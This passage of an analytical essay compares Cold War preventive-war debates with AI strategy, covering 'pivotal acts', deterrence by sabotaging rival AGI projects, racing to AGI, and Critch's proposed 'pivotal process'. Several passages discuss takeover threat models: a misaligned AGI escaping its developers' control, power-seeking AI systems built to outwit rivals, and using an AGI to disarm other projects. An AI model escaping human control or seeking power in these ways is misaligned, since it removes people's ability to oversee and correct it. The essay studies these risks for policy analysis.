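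The mathematician John von Neumann favored an attack without conditions. According to his obituary in *Life*, *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), he urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons at once and use them before the Soviets had any. He believed that the world had become too small for independent nations and that world government was inevitable, but that it could never come about while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. *Life* quoted him as saying in 1950 that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. The magazine printed the remark after his death without naming anyone who heard it, so the exact wording is uncertain. By 1950 the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, so he could no longer have been trying to preserve a monopoly.

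In April 1948, Winston Churchill similarly proposed that Britain and the United States give the Soviet Union an atomic ultimatum to leave Berlin and East Germany, according to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive about released British records.

### Why a shrinking lead invites an attack

Political scientists explain this kind of reasoning as a commitment problem. James Fearon gave the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. But a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep to the settlement once it is strong enough to demand more. Its rival may therefore attack while it still has the advantage, even if neither government is especially aggressive and both know exactly how strong the other is.

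Suppose two states, A and B, share an income of 100 a year. If they fight today, A has a 90 percent chance of winning, the winner keeps the whole income from then on, and the war costs each side the equivalent of 10 a year. War today is therefore worth 80 a year to A and nothing to B, so both would be better off if A took 85 a year and B took 15. But in four years B will be as strong as A. War will then be worth 40 a year to each, and B will no longer accept 15.

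Over 50 years, A can expect 4,000 from fighting now. If it keeps the peace, it gets at most 100 a year for four years and perhaps only 40 a year for the other 46, for a total of 2,240. To prefer peace, A would have to believe that B will leave it more than 78 a year after catching up. B might sincerely promise this today, but nothing would force B to keep the promise.

In 1950, *Time*'s *Background For War* described the case for preventive war, which was that the American advantage in atomic weapons would never be greater and would almost certainly shrink, so there was no reason to wait.

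The argument depends heavily on how likely the attack is to succeed. If A's chance of winning today is 60 percent instead of 90, fighting is worth only 2,500, less than the 2,700 A would get from taking everything for four years and splitting the income equally afterward. A shrinking lead gives a state a reason to attack only if the lead is large enough to win the war.

### What the bomb could do

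The American lead probably wasn't large enough. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949, according to figures cited in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early nuclear diplomacy and its lessons for AI. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a military committee's 1949 estimate of the effects of an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. The committee found that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but wouldn't greatly weaken the people's will, and might even make them more willing to fight.

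The war plan the American chiefs of staff approved that December assumed bombing would not stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The Allies would have had to fight their way back onto the continent, as they had in 1944. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, neither side's planners thought in those years that the atomic bomb alone could win a world war. *Time* reached a similar conclusion in 1950 and called preventive war a military blunder "of tragic proportions".

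The argument for a pivotal act assumes that the first actor with the decisive technology can end the danger. In the 1940s, the United States had the technology but could not have ended the danger without sacrifices its own people would have rejected. Even after a victory, it would have had to police other countries for decades. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, so keeping the monopoly would have meant restraining two allies as well as an enemy.

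Preventive war still had supporters in Washington. Gentile describes a December 1947 report on the atomic tests at Bikini that called for the United States to be ready to attack before an enemy could seriously damage it. The chiefs of staff marked the relevant paragraphs for President Truman and left the decision to him. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview the same year and lost his post.

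Preventive war never became official policy. Truman later wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace". NSC 68, a major American strategy document of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly on the grounds that many people at home and abroad would doubt that it was just, which would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order after the war. A group that destroyed the world's AI chips would face the same problem with the governments whose cooperation it needed.

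Supporters of preventive war also assumed that the enemy reasoned as they did. Gentile notes that many American officers expected the Soviets to open any war with a surprise air attack, and used this expectation to justify preparing one of their own. Critch predicts a similar fear among AI laboratories if one of them plans to shut down the rest.

### The Baruch Plan

The negotiated alternative began with the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted it for the State Department. They thought inspections alone wouldn't be enough, so they proposed a new United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all uranium and other fissionable raw materials and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run power plants under license. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes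 the plan as relying more on openness and cooperation than on punishment.

The consultants proposed to address the commitment problem by spreading the authority's plants across many countries, so that if the agreement collapsed, every country would start the arms race from roughly the same position. No country would have to trust a rival's promise very far, because breaking it would bring little advantage. The consultants also wrongly believed that the authority could supply power plants with "denatured" material that was useless for bombs.

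Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman sent to the UN, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. He opened by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Baruch wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to punish violators quickly, possibly with an atomic attack. His plan would also have left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

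The order of the steps mattered most. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only in later stages. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have collected the Soviet information and then abandoned the process, losing little. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with all countries banning atomic weapons and destroying them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Domestic law would determine the penalties for violations, and the Security Council veto would remain.

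Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first, so both faced a commitment problem. The Soviet Union couldn't be sure that the Americans would disarm after learning where Soviet mines and factories were, and the Americans couldn't be sure that the Soviets would stop their own project after the American bombs were gone. In the December 1946 vote, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto.

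A better sequence probably would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, since the two powers had conflicting interests all over the world and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the Americans had given up any hope of agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviets also wanted propaganda, as well as information about the American program. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb.

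The monopoly made trust harder. Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with atomic bombs, but, according to Holloway, Stalin feared that the Americans would use them to pressure him. The Americans hoped the bomb would make him more willing to compromise, but he took a harder line at a meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945 because he thought giving way would look weak and invite further demands. The bomb did have some benefit, because it also made him more cautious about war.

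This partly confirms Critch's prediction about fear but complicates his remedy. Stalin reacted to the weapon and its use against Japan before any American official had publicly proposed a preventive war. A laboratory with a decisive lead might therefore frighten its rivals even if it sincerely rejected a pivotal act. Critch hopes that demonstrations of AI will persuade governments to regulate it. The bombing of Hiroshima persuaded many people that international control was necessary, but it also sped up the Soviet project and led Britain to restart its own.

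In 1957 governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has much weaker powers than Baruch wanted. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post comparing the episode with AI, tentatively suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology.

### How long the lead lasted

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the American wartime research, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was off by about a year. In January 1947 General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, expected a Soviet bomb within a few years, which was about right. The CIA did much worse, as the test came several years before the date it considered probable, even though the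 Soviets had missed their own target by twenty months.

Russell's letter to Marseille shows how such errors could affect a decision. Professional strategists had told him that the West would be in a stronger position in a few years and that the Soviet Union would still have no atomic bombs. Less than 16 months after the letter, the Soviet Union had one. A government that followed this advice and waited would have lost its monopoly before it acted.

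In the earlier model of when to attempt a pivotal act, a secure lead gives the leading group time to make the act safer. The nuclear case suggests that the group may not know how long its lead will last. It may wait too long if it trusts an optimistic estimate, but allowing for an error of several years may lead it to act while its own system is still dangerous.

### The forecast of doom

Von Neumann said that with the Russians it was "not a question of whether but when". Russell was less certain, but in 1948 he expected a war. He thought a stable division of the world between the two blocs was unlikely and a Soviet return to capitalism highly improbable. Blitz points out that both eventually happened.

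In the early 1950s Russell put the odds of war at six to four. If he had meant a war within ten years, the implied hazard would be about 9 percent a year, and the chance of getting through eighty years without war at that rate would be less than 0.1 percent. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, which is strong evidence against a constant hazard that high.

Eighty years without a nuclear war is much weaker evidence against a lower annual hazard. At 1 percent a year, the chance of such a record is 45 percent, so it would not be surprising. The table applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, to five possible hazards, assuming they are equally likely at the start.

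| Yearly hazard | Chance of eighty years without nuclear war | Probability of this hazard after eighty such years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 41% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 30% |
| 1% | 45% | 20% |
| 2% | 20% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% | under 1% |

The record nearly rules out a 5 percent annual chance of nuclear war, but it makes an annual chance of 0.1 percent only about twice as likely as 1 percent. Over the next eighty years, those two rates imply an 8 percent and a 55 percent chance of nuclear war, respectively.

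Published estimates fall within much the same range. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the engineer Martin Hellman estimated only the risk of full-scale war from a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. He multiplied the frequency of events that could start such a crisis by rough probabilities for each further step toward war, and got 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, or about 2 to 33 percent over eighty years. Other routes to war, such as false alarms, would add to the total. The upper annual estimate is 25 times the lower one because almost every step depends on judgment.

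Past survival is also subject to a selection effect. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so survivors will always find that humanity has survived, however great the hazard was. This matters much more for human extinction caused by AI than for nuclear war, which would probably leave many people alive. Some philosophers think that past survival is almost no evidence of safety from extinction.

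Even a correct forecast of doom wouldn't have been enough to justify an attack. Let P be the chance of a later nuclear war if nobody attacks, s the chance that an attack would prevent that war for good, and c the damage done by the early war as a fraction of the damage from the later one. Without an attack the expected damage is P. With one it is c + (1 − s)P, so attacking reduces it only if

c < sP

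If a later war is certain and an attack has an even chance of preventing it, the early war must do less than half as much damage as the later one. If the risk of a later war is instead 1 percent a year over eighty years, its total probability, P, is 55 percent and the limit drops to about 28 percent. If the attack also has only a one-in-five chance of preventing the later war, as the American studies make plausible, the limit is 11 percent.

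The advocates of preventive war were right that later weapons would be far more destructive. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb more than 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which made an early war look small in comparison. But they overestimated P, and probably s as well. If the United States had attacked, it might never have discovered the mistake. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, warns that heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that it was real.

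### Where bombs and AGI differ

Bostrom discusses the American monopoly in *Superintelligence* when he asks whether a group with a decisive lead would use it to take control of the world. He suggests that human leaders may hold back because they are uncertain, divided or unwilling to gamble, and that a superintelligent AI might have none of these reasons for restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe think nuclear history is useful for AI policy but list many differences between the two cases, some of which strengthen the case for a pivotal act while others weaken it.

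An atomic bomb does nothing until people use it. Zaidi and Dafoe expect accidents to be harder to prevent with AI than with bombs, because AI is a complex, adaptive system. A rival laboratory might sincerely promise to be careful and still lose control of its AGI, so solving the commitment problem between people wouldn't remove the danger. This makes waiting riskier than it was in the 1940s. But whoever attempts the pivotal act faces the same difficulty. A group using an AGI to disarm the world would first need to establish that the AGI had no goals of its own, whereas Truman could already be confident of this about his bombs.

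Fissile material is scarce, and turning it into a bomb takes large, specialized plants. Countries can monitor those plants without disrupting much of the rest of industry. AI has lower barriers to entry, is already spread throughout the economy, and comes mostly from private companies. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can easily copy them. An AI treaty, such as the proposed international halt, would therefore be harder to verify than the Baruch Plan. A monopoly won by force would be harder to maintain for the same reasons.

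Deterrence is the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI for anyone reassured by eighty years without nuclear war. According to Holloway, by the mid-1950s the leaders of the nuclear powers understood that nuclear war was unacceptable, and each knew that the others understood this too. The end of the American monopoly, which Russell and von Neumann had wanted to prevent, thus helped restrain both sides. Nuclear weapons also bring little further advantage once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful, so two AI powers might never reach a similar balance.

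Threats of retaliation work on governments because their leaders have cities, armies and their own lives to lose. Some strategists now want to deter states from seeking an AI monopoly by threatening to sabotage their projects. Such a threat might restrain the people running a project, but it would not restrain an unaligned AGI that had already escaped their control, and it might not work on developers who were convinced their system was safe.

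## Deterrence by sabotage: how rivals may answer a bid for monopoly

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the best-known plan for deterring an AI monopoly, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still retaliate. Under MAIM, states don't seek sole control of the most powerful AI because their rivals would sabotage the attempt.

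Foreign governments would probably see a planned pivotal act as a bid for monopoly. Critch's essay deals mostly with how companies would react, but states can also respond with espionage, hacking and missile strikes.

### How the threat is supposed to work

According to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post that presents the strategy, states have two reasons to sabotage a rival's project. The rival may lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it may keep control and directly threaten other states' survival. A government that fears both outcomes has reason to sabotage the project without deciding which is more likely.

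A rival state could escalate its response in stages. It would first spy on the project, then might secretly degrade its training runs, then openly attack its computers. Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attacks on data centers or their power supply as a last resort. They think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

The threat can deter only if rivals can detect the project and attack it in some way. Both sides also need roughly the same idea of what would trigger a response, because a government can't deliberately avoid a trigger it doesn't know about.

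The threat also has to work before the project succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, compares the two cases. Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, V the value of winning, D the damage from a nuclear war and I the fixed cost of acting. Striking first is worthwhile only if

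V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. V must exceed about 122 if the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, and 9,100 if the chance is 10 percent. Hidden missiles and submarines are therefore a powerful deterrent, because they lower the chance of success. The paper assumes that nobody could retaliate against the winner of an AGI race, because an aligned AGI would give its owner complete dominance. If the winner's AGI turned out to be unaligned, the loser would suffer the full catastrophe too.

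*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, restates the argument for MAIM as three claims. First, China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Second, China will therefore sabotage the US project or threaten to. Third, the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

If each claim has a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, MAIM has only about a 34 percent chance of preventing the project. There is also a 15 percent chance that only the third claim is false, in which case China attacks or threatens to and the United States carries on regardless. This is the most dangerous outcome, and it happens because the threat is serious.

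### The rival's decision

A simple rule captures the rival's choice. Let q be the probability, as the rival sees it, that the project will impose its will on everyone else. L is the rival's loss if this happens, and C is the cost of attacking, including the risk of a wider war. If an attack is certain to stop the project, the rival should attack when

q·L > C

Suppose L is 100 and C is 10. A rival that puts q at 5 percent expects to lose 5 by doing nothing, which is less than the cost of an attack, so it holds back. Suppose the project then announces that it will use its AGI to disarm all the others. Its technology hasn't changed, but if the announcement raises q to 30 percent, the expected loss rises to 30 and the rival should attack.

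Politicians can raise q without mentioning a pivotal act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It also quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who took these statements literally would have some reason to think that the United States would use AGI for more than commerce.

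A promise not to dominate anyone might not reassure a rival. If the rival also sees a probability u that the project will lose control of its AI, with the same loss L, the left side of the rule becomes (q + u)·L. With q at 5 percent and u at 8 percent, the expected loss is 13 and attacking is worthwhile. A laboratory that sincerely rejected a pivotal act would still have to convince foreign governments that its system was safe.

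A project can try to keep q low by hiding its plan, but a rival may treat concealment as evidence of a bid for domination. Suppose the rival starts with q at 5 percent and believes that a project bent on domination would conceal its work 90 percent of the time, while a harmless project would do so 30 percent of the time to protect trade secrets. By Bayes' rule, seeing concealment raises q to about 14 percent, which is enough to justify an attack. If harmless projects conceal their work 80 percent of the time, q rises only to about 6 percent and the rival holds back. Secrecy is therefore safest when harmless projects are usually secretive too. If it failed, the rival would discover both the plan and the attempt to deceive.

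A project could make an attack less attractive by protecting itself. If an attack would stop the project only with probability s, the rival should attack when s·q·L exceeds C. The table shows how high q must be for an attack to be worthwhile when L is 100.

| Chance that the attack works | Attack costs 10 | Attack costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 25% | 40% | never worthwhile |

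Strong defenses could protect a pivotal act from sabotage, in which case MAIM would no longer deter it. But defenses take time to build, and a rival that sees them going up has a reason to attack before they are finished.

### Red lines, hidden projects and escalation

Critics doubt that rivals could agree on what should trigger an attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Tests of its abilities are also imprecise, so two governments may reach very different estimates of q for the same project. A training run for a commercial product might look much like one for a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that states should distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones and make the ladder of responses clear in advance. That would help, but rivals able to agree on such definitions and check each other's data centers would already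 have much of what they need for a treaty.

Even a clear line won't deter leaders who don't know that their rivals are serious. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. They worry, as people do about nuclear weapons, that someone will always be unaware of the threat.

Their objection about hidden and dispersed projects is more damaging in the long run. Large data centers are hard to hide, but algorithms and chips keep improving, and developers are learning to train AI on computers in many places. Eventually a project could pass today's frontier without one large site for rivals to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could slow AI down but probably couldn't stop it permanently. In the hazard model, MAIM resembles an act that brings only a respite, so its value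 depends on what people do with the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* pairs deterrence with nonproliferation, keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, whom the threat of sabotage might not deter.

For now, rivals can reach the data centers they would target. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence about what one nuclear power would do to another. At least one American policy proposal would have the government consider military strikes on Chinese data centers if China came close to AGI first.

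Hendrycks and colleagues hope to limit the danger of escalation by having states start with covert sabotage and build their data centers far from cities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that cyberattacks and covert sabotage may stop working, because a well-funded project could use many AI systems to find and repair its own security holes, and better surveillance could expose saboteurs. Rivals would then have only missiles left. If a government had begun hiding its work, they might also fire at the wrong building.

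Making sabotage less likely to escalate can raise the overall risk of nuclear war, because rivals become more willing to attack. Suppose an attack causes the rival a direct loss of 5, and a nuclear war would cause it a loss of 100. If the attack has a 40 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, C is 45, and a rival with q at 30 percent holds back. If remote sites and clear signals reduce that chance to 5 percent, C falls to 10 and the rival attacks. The risk of nuclear war from sabotage has then risen from zero to 5 percent. This is an improvement only if the more credible threat persuades the project to stop before the rival attacks, as supporters of MAIM expect.

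Long-lasting deterrence could help or hinder alignment. It would give researchers more time, but states might use that time to build AI systems designed to police and outwit their rivals, and such systems might be especially inclined to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say which effect would be larger, or whether deterrence carries more nuclear risk than an open race. They still think carefully designed deterrence deserves study, particularly if strong evidence emerged that an AI catastrophe or a rival's dominance was imminent.

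Others would rather not rely on threats at all. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a RAND newsletter, calls MAIM compelling but proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in its place. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI systems harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. In the rule, resilience lowers L. A rival that expects to lose 30 instead of 100 when somebody else gets AGI first should attack only when q exceeds 33 percent. Resilience would work much less well against a pivotal act, which aims to leave rivals with no AGI at all.

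### Would states really attack?

The American research organization RAND has published the most direct work on this question. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) list variables that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

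This finding is a problem for both MAIM and pivotal acts. A state that used its AGI to shut down all other projects would be making a preventive attack to keep a monopoly, which is more likely than the sabotage that MAIM depends on. One possible explanation, based on the attack rule, is that a state that already has AGI may expect its attack to work better and with fewer losses, whereas a state that is behind has to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast.

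Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival's project. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes this more dangerous, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

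The loss L is also disputed. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, who gave the standard account of the commitment problem, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, a nuclear power that lost the AGI race could still defend its independence and would have less reason to attack. But if it feared for its missiles, even wrongly, it would be quicker to use them in a crisis.

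So the probability of an attack depends heavily on what leaders believe. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) wrote that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He saw a dilemma here for people who advise on AI policy, who can either explain fully how much AI could change the world, which might encourage an attack, or mostly avoid the subject. The demonstrations Critch hopes for have the same problem, because a demonstration that persuades one government to regulate might persuade another to attack.

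Formal models tend to be less reassuring than Burdette and Demelash. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) treats the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the first, a one-off prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. By contrast, successful deterrence under MAIM would involve fairly little actual sabotage, because the threat of it is supposed to prevent the dangerous project. The situation becomes less stable when Root adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, or the possibility of a preemptive strike.

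Root's last extension adds cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment and proliferation. In this version, the two countries may have reason to cooperate on nonproliferation if both recognize these risks. Supporters of pivotal acts usually cite cumulative risk also, but as a reason for one actor to take control.

War games offer some evidence about how people behave under these pressures. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game, typically with four teams, in which players act for governments such as China and the United States and for other key actors in the AI race. The developers found that companies usually started racing and stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes turned to military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI".

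RAND ran a series of exercises about the day after somebody develops AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one called "Two Moonshots". Participants who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought the government had.

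Players in a game don't have to live with a nuclear war, so they may attack more readily than real leaders would. The designers also decide how powerful AI becomes and what attacks can achieve. The exercises are better evidence of how people reason about attacking than of how likely an attack is. The players' reasoning fits the attack rule, since people are more willing to use force when they see that they are losing a decisive advantage.

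### The case against racing to AGI

Anyone planning a pivotal act has to get a safe AGI first, which usually means racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also wrote *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that racing is against a country's own interests, even if that country wins. For the sake of argument, they grant the racers' main assumptions, including that AGI is feasible soon and that sole control of it would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.

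The paper then lists five catastrophic risks: takeover by a misaligned AGI, misuse of an aligned one, preventive war, a series of shocks that destroys society's ability to recover, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving alignment would remove only the first. Addressing the others requires laws, agreements and institutions, which take time to build. Racing leaves less time to build them and rewards secrecy.

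Racing also makes safety research less useful. Tests that show a system is too dangerous to release achieve little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If a race doubles the speed of AI progress, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would dominate. To dominate, a country might need to be many generations of AI ahead, which would be hard while other states could steal its models. They rate AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where a company at the top level can keep out the most capable states.

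They summarize the argument with payoffs for two countries. At first, each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 to account for the risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because of their doubts about dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

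With these numbers, racing still never does worse than holding back. The two are equally good if the rival holds back, and racing is better by 1 if the rival races. The argument therefore depends on their further claim that racing provokes the rival to race as well. Suppose the rival has a 30 percent chance of racing if the first country holds back. Holding back is then worth 0.7 × 3, or 2.1. Racing is worth 2.4 if the rival's chance stays at 30 percent, but only 1.2 if it jumps to 90. The two options are equal at 45 percent, so even moderate provocation makes racing the worse choice. (The payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little.)

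Some evidence suggests that the rival's choice is still open. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited research that found no evidence, in public rhetoric or investment, that China was racing to AGI. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear set on racing to superintelligence.

A supporter of pivotal acts could object that the payoffs cover only two countries and don't change with time. If smaller groups keep getting closer to AGI while the two powers hold back, the payoff for mutual restraint won't stay at 3. The objection is fair, so restraint between the two powers has to come with some way of controlling everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want international agreements with verification and enforcement, which they consider essential to any acceptable route to AGI.

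### Could a fast act leave rivals no time?

A defender of pivotal acts can reply that rivals can't sabotage a project if they don't recognize the threat in time. If AI began improving itself very quickly, a project might go from looking harmless to being unstoppable in weeks, and it would complete the act while foreign governments were still arguing about the evidence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that very rapid self-improvement also makes the project more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no human group has the advantage. The project would also lose the months when, according to the earlier model of timing, a group gains most from making its system safer. Rivals might still notice the factories and machines that the act requires.

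Speed also affects what rivals do beforehand. Suppose a rival can attack now or wait, and let w be the probability that it would get a clear warning in time to attack later. If the warning comes, the rival pays C. If the project strikes without warning, the rival loses L. The expected cost of waiting is

q(wC + (1 − w)L)

With the same numbers as before (q at 30 percent, L at 100 and C at 10), a rival that is sure to get a warning has an expected loss of only 3 from waiting, compared with 10 from attacking now, so it waits. If it expects no warning, its expected loss from waiting is 30 and it should attack at once. Waiting is better only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 74 percent. A project known to be capable of a sudden act therefore gives its rivals a reason to attack early, on weak evidence.

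The reply is strongest for a group that nobody suspects. If q is 5 percent, rivals have no reason to attack even if they expect no warning. But once rivals suspect a pivotal act, the group can persuade them to wait only by convincing them that they would have warning of it, and that warning would give them time to stop it.

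## Critch's pivotal process: many actors in place of one

Foreign governments have reason to sabotage a pivotal act because it would leave one group in control of everyone else. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, his second essay of 2022, Critch looks for a way to make an equally large change without giving anyone that control. He agrees that humanity is on a dangerous path and needs to change course. He objects only to having a single actor, whether a person, an institution or an AI, make the whole change.

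Critch defines a pivotal outcome as a change in the world large enough to put humanity on a safer path. He calls it a pivotal act when one institution imposes that change, and a pivotal process when several companies and governments each bring about part of it.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. The system also includes a network of non-nuclear devices that can emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. Some companies might design and build these devices, and governments might install them on their own territory. Critch admits that the example would need many more details and improvements before it could make the world safe, but he asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would do so.

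Critch thinks a process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece rather than all at once. He also thinks it is easier, since it avoids the alarm and the hiring problems he described in his first essay. People willing to invade other companies' property could also endanger their own employer, he argues, and he imagines a chief executive wondering whether one of them will slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company for the greater good. He considers the coordination problems a process involves very difficult, and doesn't predict that humanity will solve them.

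Critch quotes with approval Yudkowsky's argument that an AI that is safe merely because it is weak could not stop all other AGI projects. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody has to align a dangerously powerful AI, while Critch concludes that nobody should try to stop the other projects with a single source of power. Critch's conclusion follows only if dangerous power becomes safer when many actors share it. This is plausible for governments, which can restrain each other, but less plausible if every participant needs a powerful AI to do its part, because people would then have to align many dangerous systems instead of one.

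### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the immune system sounds mild only because Critch describes it vaguely. He asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AGIs would have to rewrite the world's software so that nobody could hack it, even through hardware flaws such as Rowhammer. In a Rowhammer attack, a program disturbs a memory chip until nearby bits flip.

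Yudkowsky thought that a global dictatorship would have to run the emitters, and he then asked how it would monitor every computer in the world and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He asked whether AI drones would kill the political leaders who opposed the plan, to keep civilian casualties low. He also asked who would control the drones and how citizens could be sure that the dictatorship would stay friendly. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until Critch made it less vague.

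Yudkowsky is right that dividing a job among many institutions doesn't make it voluntary. Suppose the hazard is 5 percent a year, and the countries that account for 90 percent of it join the process and eliminate their share. The remaining hazard is 0.5 percent a year, or a 22 percent risk over 50 years. But if half of the dangerous projects in those countries move to a country that stayed out, the hazard is 2.75 percent a year and the 50-year risk is 75 percent. The participants would then have to accept that risk, persuade the other countries to join, or force them.

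He doesn't show that force would require a world dictatorship. Each government could run the emitters on its own territory under its own laws, and a group of governments could pressure a holdout by cutting off trade or chips. Power shared by several governments is also easier to challenge than power held by one laboratory. The reply also doesn't answer Critch's earlier objection. Even if both routes end in the same amount of coercion, a secret plan by one competitor may cause more fear along the way than public negotiations would.

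Yudkowsky can also be asked for details, since he has never named the easier act that burning the GPUs stands in for. But his example has the advantage, as another commenter pointed out, that it is clear why a world in which nobody else has the hardware for AGI would be safe from AGI. The commenter did not find it clear why the immune system would make the world safe, and thought the general advantages of a process meant little without a concrete example that would work.

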